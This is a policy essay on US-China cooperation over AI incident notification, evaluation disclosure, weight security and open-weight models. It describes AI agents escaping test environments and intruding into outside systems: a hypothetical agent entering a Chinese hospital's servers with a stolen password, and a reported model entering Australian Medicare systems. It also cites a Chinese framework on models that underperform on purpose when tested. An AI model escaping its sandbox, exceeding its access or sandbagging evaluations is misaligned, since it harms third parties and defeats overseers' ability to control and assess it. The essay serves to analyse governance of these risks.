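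The embarrassed Soviet government thus helped create the remedy. Experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in four weeks that summer, building on voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued the year before. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed it on 26 September 1986. By then, secrecy about the accident was pointless because countries across Europe had measured the fallout. No AI accident has yet been so widely detected that hiding it would be pointless.

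The convention requires states to report the facts of an accident without assigning blame. A state must warn others "forthwith" if an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect safety in another state. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility involved, the known or suspected cause, and any information that would help others protect people, such as measurements and weather forecasts. It can mark some of this information as confidential. Each country names a contact point. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers promised to report those voluntarily.

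The convention never defines how much radiation is significant for safety, so in practice the country where the accident happened decides. Governments have complied best when everyone could see the accident, as at Fukushima in 2011, when Japan supplied a stream of information. Even then, South Korea complained that Japan had released contaminated water into the sea without telling it first. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. A large group of scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied that any accident had happened there. The amounts reaching Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that it owed nobody a warning even if the scientists were right.

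China had its own dispute over the threshold for reporting. In June 2021, CNN reported that the French company Framatome had warned the US government of an "imminent radiological threat" at the Taishan nuclear plant, which it helps to run. Chinese regulators answered that about five of more than 60,000 fuel rods had damaged casings, which was normal, and that nothing had leaked outside. They may well have been correct, but their explanation came after the news report and so looked like damage control. An early notice about a minor fault would have hurt China's standing less, although no rule required one.

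### A test that escapes onto foreign servers

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, and developers test agents in closed-off networks. Suppose that an American company's agent finds a way out of such a network and uses a stolen password to enter a Chinese hospital group's servers. Without a warning, events might go like this:

1. The hospital's technicians notice an intruder connecting from American addresses. If the damage is large enough, they report it within hours under China's rules.
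2. Chinese investigators suspect American spies. They would have a recent reason to, since in October 2025 the Ministry of State Security publicly accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.
3. The company stops the agent after an hour and a half, then spends days working out what it did. Nobody has been hurt, so Californian law may not require a report at all.
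4. Beijing accuses Washington of attacking a hospital. American officials deny it truthfully, without knowing what happened.

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one of the two countries could misread a technical accident as an attack, because they have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

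A minimal notice could prevent it in a few sentences:

> Between 03:40 and 05:10 UTC today, an AI system under test at a company in the United States entered computers in China without authorisation. The addresses are attached. The company has stopped the system. No government agency directed the intrusion. We advise the owners to change passwords and check for altered files. We will send more information within 72 hours.

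The notice omits the names of the company and the model, the purpose of the test, the way the agent got out, and any apology. The hospital needs none of these to protect itself. Leaving out a software flaw that the agent had discovered and used would be hardest to defend, because the hospital would want to know about it. But the flaw might also exist in American systems, and describing it would give Chinese intelligence a way into them. The sender could wait until the software's maker had a fix ready and then tell everyone at once.

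Beijing would have reason to doubt that no agency was involved, since a spy caught in the act would say the same thing. Investigators can partly address this doubt by comparing the times and addresses with the hospital's own records and checking whether the activity stopped when Washington said it did. A warning that arrives before any complaint is also much more convincing than one that follows an accusation, because a spy agency that has not been noticed gains nothing by pointing its victim to the intrusion.

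### American accidents and Chinese silence

The example uses an American company because the best-known incidents of 2026 were American. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is a US ally, and the matter remained a data protection issue, but a similar intrusion into a Chinese government service would have looked like espionage.

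The false intelligence report about a Chinese cargo ship was also an American incident, but no model escaped. An incident channel that covered only models escaping control would exclude it, even though the report brought armed Americans closer to a Chinese crew than any escaped agent has.

Given this record, the United States would probably send the first notices. If it kept sending them and China sent none, members of Congress might complain that the Treasury was apologising to Beijing. But an official notice about an incident that is already public admits almost nothing new, and OpenAI had already published its account of the Australian case. The United States could also present frequent notices as evidence that its companies look for problems and disclose them.

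American accidents make it easier for Beijing to join the channel, because they keep it from looking like a way to supervise China. They also raise the question of why Chinese developers have reported so little. Those developers may have fewer accidents, monitor their models less closely, or keep quiet about what goes wrong. If Washington had already sent several routine notices, Beijing could send its first without seeming to confess to anything unusual.

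After the Manhattan talks, Treasury Secretary Bessent called for less opacity between the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", according to Stanciuc. This wording ranks China second and can be heard as calling China the opaque one. The channel scores 0 for rank as the two governments wrote it, but would score at least 1 as Bessent described it.

### If a government stays silent

A government can hide some AI incidents from its rival, as critics of any notification duty point out, but reporting is better for its standing when discovery is likely. Suppose that a government loses 2 points of standing if it reports an accident, 8 if it hides the accident and the rival finds out, and none if the secret holds. Silence is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. When an agent escapes inside its developer's own building, that chance may be 5 percent, and a government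 that cared only about its standing would keep quiet. When an agent has broken into the rival's servers, the chance may be 60 percent, and the government would lose 4.8 points on average by staying silent, compared with 2 by reporting.

A reporting threshold based on unauthorised entry into the other country's computers would therefore cover the incidents that are most dangerous to hide. Detection is still imperfect. Sweden's instruments could identify fallout from a reactor, but a server's log shows only that there was an intruder, not whether it was a person or an AI agent. A skilled agent may also route its traffic through other countries or delete the log.

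The governments could make silence more visible by giving each other the right to ask about a suspected incident. In 1990, European states, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that any of them could request an explanation of unusual troop movements, and that the state asked had to reply within 48 hours. In February 2022 Ukraine used this procedure to ask Russia about the forces gathering near its border, and Russia did not answer. The request did not prevent the invasion, but it made Russia's silence public. For AI, a Chinese official who had found a strange intruder could ask the American contact whether a company had lost control of an agent, and the answer might be only "we are checking". China would also lose less face by asking than by accusing the United States in public and turning out to be wrong.

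Such a system would not cover accidents that never leave a laboratory. These may be the most informative, because they show how models get around restrictions before anyone is harmed. But neither government could tell whether the other was reporting them, so requiring reports would invite cheating and accusations. They fit better in a routine exchange, where each side chooses which cases to describe and can begin with those its companies have already published.

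## Disclosing how models are tested and what the tests find

Accidents inside a laboratory often happen while engineers are testing a model, so a government that describes them also reveals something about its tests. A rival can ask about the tests directly. Such a request takes one of four forms, and some reveal far more about a country's technology than others:

- Sharing test methods: testers explain how they set up an evaluation, for instance how many attempts a model gets and what counts as success. The rival learns what they know how to look for, but not how good any model is.
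- Sharing danger thresholds: developers state the level of ability at which they would add safeguards or stop. Nobody can infer a current model's ability from the threshold alone, but when a developer adds the safeguards, outsiders can guess that a model has come close.
- Publishing results: developers or governments report how models scored, which shows what the models can do.
- Letting outsiders test: people from another organisation or country run the tests, so the developer no longer decides which scores they see.

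### What Chinese bodies already publish

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published some of the most detailed Chinese tests of dangerous abilities. Its tests follow a framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise focused on AI safety. Evaluators first ask where a model will run, who might misuse it and what abilities the misuse would require. They use the answers to define red lines, which are outcomes nobody should tolerate, and yellow lines, which are early warnings. A model in the green zone can go into routine use, and one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer should suspend work on it or keep it off the market until the risk falls.

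Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives results for 18 American, Chinese and French models:

| Risk area | Zone in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks; uncontrolled AI research | Green for all models |
| Self-replication; deception and scheming | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yellow for most |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Testers could not rule out yellow for most |
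| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, though these models were much weaker than those of late 2026. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark called the Shanghai results similar to his own company's. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents another Chinese set of frontier risk tests, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

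Chinese companies have generally disclosed less. In 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments under an industry ministry think tank. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, went further in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking tests and had vetted security partners evaluate it before the release.

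Three months later, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), Z.ai and Concordia AI proposed how to set danger thresholds for open-weight models. They adopt the red and yellow lines from the Shanghai framework, and ask developers of open-weight models to act at a lower level of dangerous ability than developers of closed ones, because a developer cannot recall published weights or control their use.

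That rule would mainly affect Chinese companies, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Beijing would probably have resented it as an American demand, but Z.ai could propose it as a Chinese developer's own view of good practice.

On 14 September 2026, the day Guo condemned "fearmongering" over Amodei's essay, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released the third edition of the government's own framework. The committee had prepared it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the previous edition drew on many of China's leading experts on AI policy, testing and standards. The framework isn't law, but regulators can measure companies against it, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in an interview reported in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

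American AI labs would recognize several of the risks in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It describes unnamed models that notice they are being tested and deliberately perform worse, and another unnamed model that broke out of its test environment and into real systems to improve its score. It also criticizes closed models, which include most of the strongest American ones, because outsiders can hardly audit them, and it lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk. The researcher Gabriel Wagner, quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

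### What American companies and CAISI publish

American developers usually say more about their own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release each major model with a long report, often called a system card, that covers tests for help with weapons, hacking and autonomous action. They have also published frameworks with thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. California's SB 53, the law that requires accident reports, also requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks and report on new frontier models.

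CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, was previously called the US AI Safety Institute. Under that name, it published joint tests of American models with its British counterpart, including one of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Since the Trump administration reorganised it in June 2025, the models named on the publications list of NIST, its parent standards institute, have been Chinese. CAISI still tests American models, but it has largely left the companies to publish the results.

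| Form | Already public in China | Already public in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Shanghai's test designs and scoring formulas | CAISI's methods, and a draft guide on measuring how much AI helps people do harm |
| Danger thresholds | The red and yellow lines | Company safety frameworks |
| Results | Shanghai's scores for Chinese and foreign models; a few companies' own scores | System cards; CAISI's scores for Chinese models |
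| Outside testing | Z.ai's vetted partners | Some tests by American and British government staff |

Each country therefore has a public institute that evaluates the other's models without having asked permission. The draft guide is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

### How a danger test becomes a league table

A model that can break into a bank is dangerous because it is capable, so a test of the danger also measures the capability. In version 1.5 of the Shanghai report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had ten models attack simulated computer systems. Each model got up to five attempts at each of 32 challenges, of four kinds:

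- 17 in which the model attacked a single vulnerable computer.
- 7 with several computers, most of which mixed harmless and vulnerable ones.
- 5 in which it had to break into one computer to reach the next.
- 3 in which a firewall protected the target.

The overall score gives the four kinds weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 59, 37, 13.3 and 33.3 percent of them, so it scored 0.2 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.333, or about 0.335. Other scores were:

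| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | ByteDance | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0.161 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 0.012 |

A safety official would conclude from these numbers that Claude needed the strongest safeguards, while an investor or a general could conclude that the best American models were ahead of the Chinese ones. The report is inconsistent about the firewalls. According to its text, no model got past any of them, but its table lists one success each for three models. Without those points, Claude would score about 0.27 and GPT-5.2 about 0.21, but the order would stay the same.

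Companies use such results as advertising. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's cybersecurity skill. When the company warned about the model, it also said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

A low score on a test of hacking ability hurts a country's prestige, because it suggests that its developers are behind. A low score on a safeguard test, such as one of whether a model refuses criminals' requests, suggests that the developers are careless and so hurts the country's reputation for good character. Ho discussed both kinds of face.

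A report can warn about models' risks without ranking the models by giving only each model's risk zone. Two models in the yellow zone may differ greatly in ability, and readers can't tell which is better. But this method fails when all the yellow-zone models come from one country, and researchers need exact scores to check each other's work.

### When CAISI graded Chinese models

In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, CAISI said that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their security flaws and censorship might endanger American national security. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign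 AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The American open-source developer Eric Hartford objected that CAISI had found no back doors and was scaring people away from openly published research.

The 2026 reports are more restrained. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) ran the open weights itself on cloud-based chips and used nine tests in five fields, of which only hacking is a dangerous ability in itself. It calculated an overall ranking as if the models were students sitting an exam. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the chance of a correct answer is

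p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the answers. It then converts ability into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, a 460-point gap that gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. CAISI also called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

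In July, CAISI judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when the model came out. Its results on safeguards were mixed. CAISI later found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was even better at hacking.

Official Chinese reactions to these grades are hard to find, perhaps because no ministry wanted to publicise them. In one positive informal reaction, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* cited CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap, along with other estimates, including one of seven months, as evidence that China was catching up fast. Five weeks after CAISI graded GLM-5.2, Z.ai published its own hacking scores for its next model, so the grading did not make the company more secretive.

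This is weak evidence of how China would respond to a request, because CAISI didn't make one. It could download the weights without anyone in China agreeing. If Beijing had to invite CAISI to grade Chinese models, its critics at home could attack that decision.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which has also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 for hacking ability, is a possible alternative. But Britain is an American ally, so Beijing may not regard its institute as neutral. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes and did not invite China.

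### Which kinds of cooperation are safest

Face aside, disclosure can also do material harm. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, weigh four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

1. The work makes AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
2. It helps the rival more than it helps one's own side.
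3. It exposes secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks.
4. It gives the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four areas of research:

| Area | Main concern | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Designers may learn about the other side's hardware or hide a back door | Less difficult |
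| Shared protocols | Governments may bend standards to their own advantage | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure, such as computers and software | The rival may use it to build stronger models, or tamper with it | More difficult |
| Evaluations | Testers may reveal how to bring out dangerous abilities, or gain access to models | More difficult |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it usually checks a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used, whereas an evaluation looks for something nobody yet knows. The two sides can also limit in advance what the check may reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries photographed each other's territory from the air, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws, so that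 any back door would probably be found.

Protocols work well as requests to a rival because they put existing knowledge into an agreed form, so nobody has to hand over a model or explain a new technique. Bucknall and colleagues include danger thresholds in this group, along with standards for reporting accidents and protecting weights. They also describe a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

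The ratings are the judgements of 22 specialists, not experimental results. They leave out benefits, so a difficult area could still be worth pursuing. They also concern security, and a request's effect on security can differ from its effect on face. A protocol reveals few secrets, but it is a set of rules, and both governments care a great deal about who writes the rules.

### Whether shared tests teach what they measure

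American officials could object that a test for dangerous abilities helps a rival acquire them. Testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques they use may work just as well for an attacker. In a harmless example from Bucknall and colleagues, testers found that models solved more problems when told to "think step by step", and developers later built that instruction into products. A test also gives anyone who wants a more dangerous model a way to measure progress.

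A developer who has the questions can also train a model on them, so that it passes without being safe or scores well without being capable. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent on a public programming test but 44 percent on one that CAISI keeps secret, while GPT-5.5 scored 81 and 78 percent. Training on the public questions could explain DeepSeek's drop, but the figures do not show that it happened. The smaller American model GPT-5.4 mini dropped just as far, from 73 to 41 percent, so the secret test may simply be harder for weaker models.

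The objection is strong for biology and hacking, where a good test question can reveal part of a method for causing harm. It is much weaker for general matters, such as how many attempts to allow, how to tell whether a model is hiding its ability, or how to organise a red team (a group that tries to make a model misbehave). Singer would begin with these. He would withhold the ways in which testers get models to disclose sensitive data, as well as specialist knowledge of fields such as biology that could increase the danger. The governments could therefore agree on how to build a test while each wrote its own questions and kept them secret.

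Much of the general knowledge about testing models is already in common use. The Shanghai laboratory's 2025 evaluations used Inspect, free testing software from the British institute, and CAISI used it to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. Refusing to discuss such software with Chinese testers would protect very little.

### What Washington would refuse to disclose

The American government would most strongly resist disclosing its classified tests of AI models on nuclear weapons, because even a list of the questions would show which steps in building a weapon its experts consider hardest. The government would also withhold CAISI's secret questions and any test that maps weaknesses in American power grids or banks. Companies would withhold results for unreleased models, which would show competitors how far ahead the companies are and what they plan to sell. Singer advises officials to consult the companies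 before the talks, since they know best which details would reveal sensitive information.

Both countries would refuse "white-box" access, which lets testers examine a model's weights, code and training data. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese analysts worry that joint tests could become a cover for spying, and would probably consider white-box inspection unacceptable. In "black-box" testing, outsiders only ask the model questions and read its answers, but they can't easily confirm that the developer has supplied the same model it sells or uses itself.

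The two sides' refusals to give access to their models are unequal because some Chinese models have open weights. Anyone can download DeepSeek's model, so CAISI can already examine its weights, though not its training data. If Beijing asked for the same access to Claude or GPT, Washington would, with good reason, treat the request as an attempt to obtain the weights. A rule that let each side examine whatever the other has published would sound fair but would apply mainly to Chinese models.

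### Who writes the tests

Cai Cuihong, a specialist on AI governance at Fudan University, set out Chinese conditions for cooperation the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises three principles. The first is that exchange must be reciprocal. It can include methods for testing and red-teaming models, but Cai wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk assessment frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". The second is that exchange must stay limited to serious risks, so that safety doesn't become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific contacts. The third is that it must be open to developing countries.

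Cai does not speak for the government, but others in China agree. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts ask why the United States keeps presenting itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal law on AI. Some also fear that a future American administration would use China's disclosures as evidence that China was breaking the rules.

The six tests give the following scores for Beijing, assuming that Washington makes the proposal, the two governments negotiate the text, and both accept the same duties.

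| Request | Rank | Authorship | Symmetry | Publicity | Reversibility | Exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share test methods | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Share danger thresholds | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Publish results | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Let the other side test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Cai rules out an arrangement in which CAISI's own tests become the standard and are required only for Chinese models. Under that arrangement, the scores for authorship and symmetry would both rise to 2, and the last total would rise to 9.

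Washington's scores differ in two rows. Publishing results would score 0 for rank as long as American models usually came first, which lowers the total to 5. Thresholds would score 1 for symmetry, because the country with the strongest models reaches any threshold first and has to add safeguards or stop while its rival catches up. That raises the total to 5, so thresholds, which Beijing could accept with little loss of face, would be harder to defend in Congress.

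Test methods are the easiest place for both countries to start. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing also proposed technical exchanges on evaluation, and Singer made nearly the same suggestion a day later. Testers from the two countries could, for example, compare ways of catching a model that underperforms on purpose. TC260 and the Shanghai laboratory have described the problem, and testers could discuss it without revealing whose models underperform on purpose most often.

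## Protecting model weights from theft

Washington would refuse to show Chinese testers the weights of Claude or GPT, and Chinese developers have as much reason to guard any model they have not published. A request for better weight security is therefore unusual because the other government already wants to protect its own property. In July 2026 Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

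The request still has a purpose, because a company deciding how well to protect its weights considers its own losses from a theft and not other people's. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $50 million in sales, and criminals would then use the model to do $500 million of damage to banks and hospitals. A developer that counts only its own loss will spend too little on security, and some of the victims may live in the rival country.

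### Five levels of security

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels (SL), each by the attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Some of the added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | Limits on who can reach the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on guarded servers, never on laptops |
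| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage with no connection to outside networks; eight layers |

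RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to planting a $180 cable that gives an attacker control of a computer. Strong protection against one does not make up for weakness against another. In 2024 no developer could reach SL5, and RAND expected that doing so would require help from national security agencies. Specialists have since written a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Even SL5 would not protect everything of value. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that an employee can give away some research ideas in a short conversation.

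The two governments' interests coincide up to SL3. Each gains if the other's developers reach that level, because it keeps models away from gangs and terrorists. At SL4 and SL5, the attackers are governments, including these two. An American official who asked Chinese companies to reach SL5 would be asking them to lock out American spies. RAND cites press reports that American agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and an FBI director's suggestion that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

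SL3 is therefore the natural level to ask for, but it may not be enough for long. RAND defined its levels in 2024, and newer models help people find and exploit software flaws. If criminal gangs can soon do what only states could do in 2024, stopping them will take SL4 measures, which will also keep out both governments' spies.

### Keeping models from criminals and terrorists

Treasury Secretary Bessent made roughly this request after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, when he said a protocol should ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Analysts at Fudan University noted that this wording shifted the discussion from rivalry between the two states to a threat they share. Scholars had already begun work on this threat. The Brookings Institution has held unofficial talks on AI with Tsinghua University since 2019 and published a report in 2026 on a common understanding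 of the risks from non-state actors, as MacCarthy and Schonander mention in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026).

Bessent also described the idea in a way that Beijing would find harder to accept. The Fudan analysts quote him as saying that Washington would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world", and that it could discuss the subject because "we are in the lead". A Chinese minister can promise to keep models from terrorists, but would lose face if the promise looked like accepting instruction in American values.

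The request would do little about the best-known Chinese models, because their weights are already public. RAND observes that protecting particular copies of a published model has no value. A criminal can download DeepSeek V4 Pro for free, for example. A promise to guard weights would cover nearly all the leading American models, but only the Chinese models that are closed or not yet released. An American critic could fairly say that it would place a greater burden on American companies than on Chinese ones. The promise would still matter when a developer holds back a dangerous model. For instance, a theft during Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights would have defeated the purpose of the delay.

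### Openness as a matter of standing

Washington could instead ask Beijing to stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of powerful models. That would address the main way criminals can obtain them, but it would also require China to give up something it advertises to the world.

In the summer of 2026, Chinese developers were publishing the weights of their flagship models. Moonshot AI released those of Kimi K3 on 27 July. *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) reports that on 13 August DeepSeek launched the official version of V4 Pro and Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters. *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (Global Times, 2026) cites an industry ministry official for that total, which presumably includes many repeated and automated downloads and is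 therefore a poor guide to the number of users.

Usage data are more informative. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, American models handled 76 percent of the traffic in September 2025. A year later Chinese models handled about three times as much as American ones, according to Huxiu. But OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to whatever is cheapest, and many large firms buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

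Beijing presents its open-weight models as generosity. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) describes them as a way to close an "intelligence gap" for less developed countries. Xi told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and 29 governments have signed the founding agreement of his World AI Cooperation Organization. If Beijing closed its models because Washington asked, those governments would see it take back a gift on its rival's instructions. Xi would also lose political standing for going back on his own speech.

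In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the China specialist Graham Webster also lists several material benefits of openness. A popular release helps a start-up attract investors and staff, and it can bring customers to Chinese cloud services. Free models also undercut expensive American ones. Chinese companies have too few chips to serve many users while training their next model, so it helps them if users run the current one on their own machines. Beijing might therefore refuse even a polite, private request.

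American policy makes the request harder to defend, because a Chinese negotiator could cite the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 in response. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the plan said open models had "geostrategic value" and promised them a supportive environment.

### Signs that Beijing may close some models

Xi's July speech also called for "security and controllability", and Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two aims. At the meetings that month, officials and companies discussed limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

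On 16 October two ministries published the draft export controls that cover 23 AI technologies. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describe the main terms:

- Companies could not export the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, or agents built for national defence and other highly sensitive uses.
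- The government could restrict exports of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model exceed that size.
- Foreigners could still use any Chinese model through a website or an app.
- Open-source releases would get simplified licences, and technology that is already public would stay outside the controls.

Chinese officials seem to have wanted to calm the industry. Six days later Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models openly and license them abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the account described the licences for open releases as automatic. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) quotes it as saying that companies could carry on with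 their business "as usual".

The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is showing it can stop the outflow but is not yet doing so. This seems right, because although automatic licences don't block anything, the officials who issue them can later refuse one, and they could present the refusal as China applying its own law for its own reasons.

Those reasons only partly match American ones. The Commerce Ministry mentioned AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. But the analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) stress the need to keep core technology from leaving the country, now that China exports technology as well as importing it. A rule with that aim could restrict a valuable model that is harmless and still allow the export of a dangerous one built with ordinary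 technology.

Webster thinks the danger of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could eventually turn Beijing against open model releases. If so, one serious attack on Chinese networks, carried out with a Chinese open model, would probably persuade officials there more than any American request.

### The copying accusations

American officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training a new model on their outputs. The weights never leave the owner's computers, but the new model gains some of the original's abilities. RAND includes distillation among the 38 methods of attack it lists and recommends, among other defences, limiting how many questions each customer can ask.

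In April 2026, a few weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department told its diplomats worldwide to raise the matter with other governments.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It accused them of taking billions of tokens, or pieces of words, from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024 (Caixin Global, 2026). The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy (CyberScoop) and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it (AP, 2026).

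DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even 100 billion copied tokens would be less than 1 percent of that, so the volume alone does not show that distillation was central to the model's training. But a small amount could still matter a great deal, because developers use much less data in the last stages of training, where good answers from a stronger model help most.

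China's Foreign Ministry replied the next day that Chinese AI came from the country's own efforts and told Washington to stop making groundless accusations, Huxiu recounts. The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) had given a fuller answer on 27 July, after American officials threatened sanctions. It called the threats "AI hegemonism", pointed out that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The point about timing is weak, since a developer can distil an earlier model to build a new one. MOFCOM made a stronger point when it noted that American industry is divided. Nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

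A request to keep AI models away from criminals would normally be ordinary advice, but from a government that has just accused Chinese developers of theft, it can imply that the models they are guarding are stolen. Researchers at Fudan University already see the distillation charge as a continuation of an older American story about Chinese theft of intellectual property. In Ho's terms, the charge attacks moral character, which is harder to repair than rank. If Washington counts distillation as theft, a Chinese promise to "prevent model theft" would also look like a confession and oblige Beijing to act against six of its best-known companies.

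The quarrel did not stop the talks. He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI in New York twelve days after the advisory, and Huxiu observes that they kept the accusations out of the discussion. The agreement that followed covers incidents and does not mention theft.

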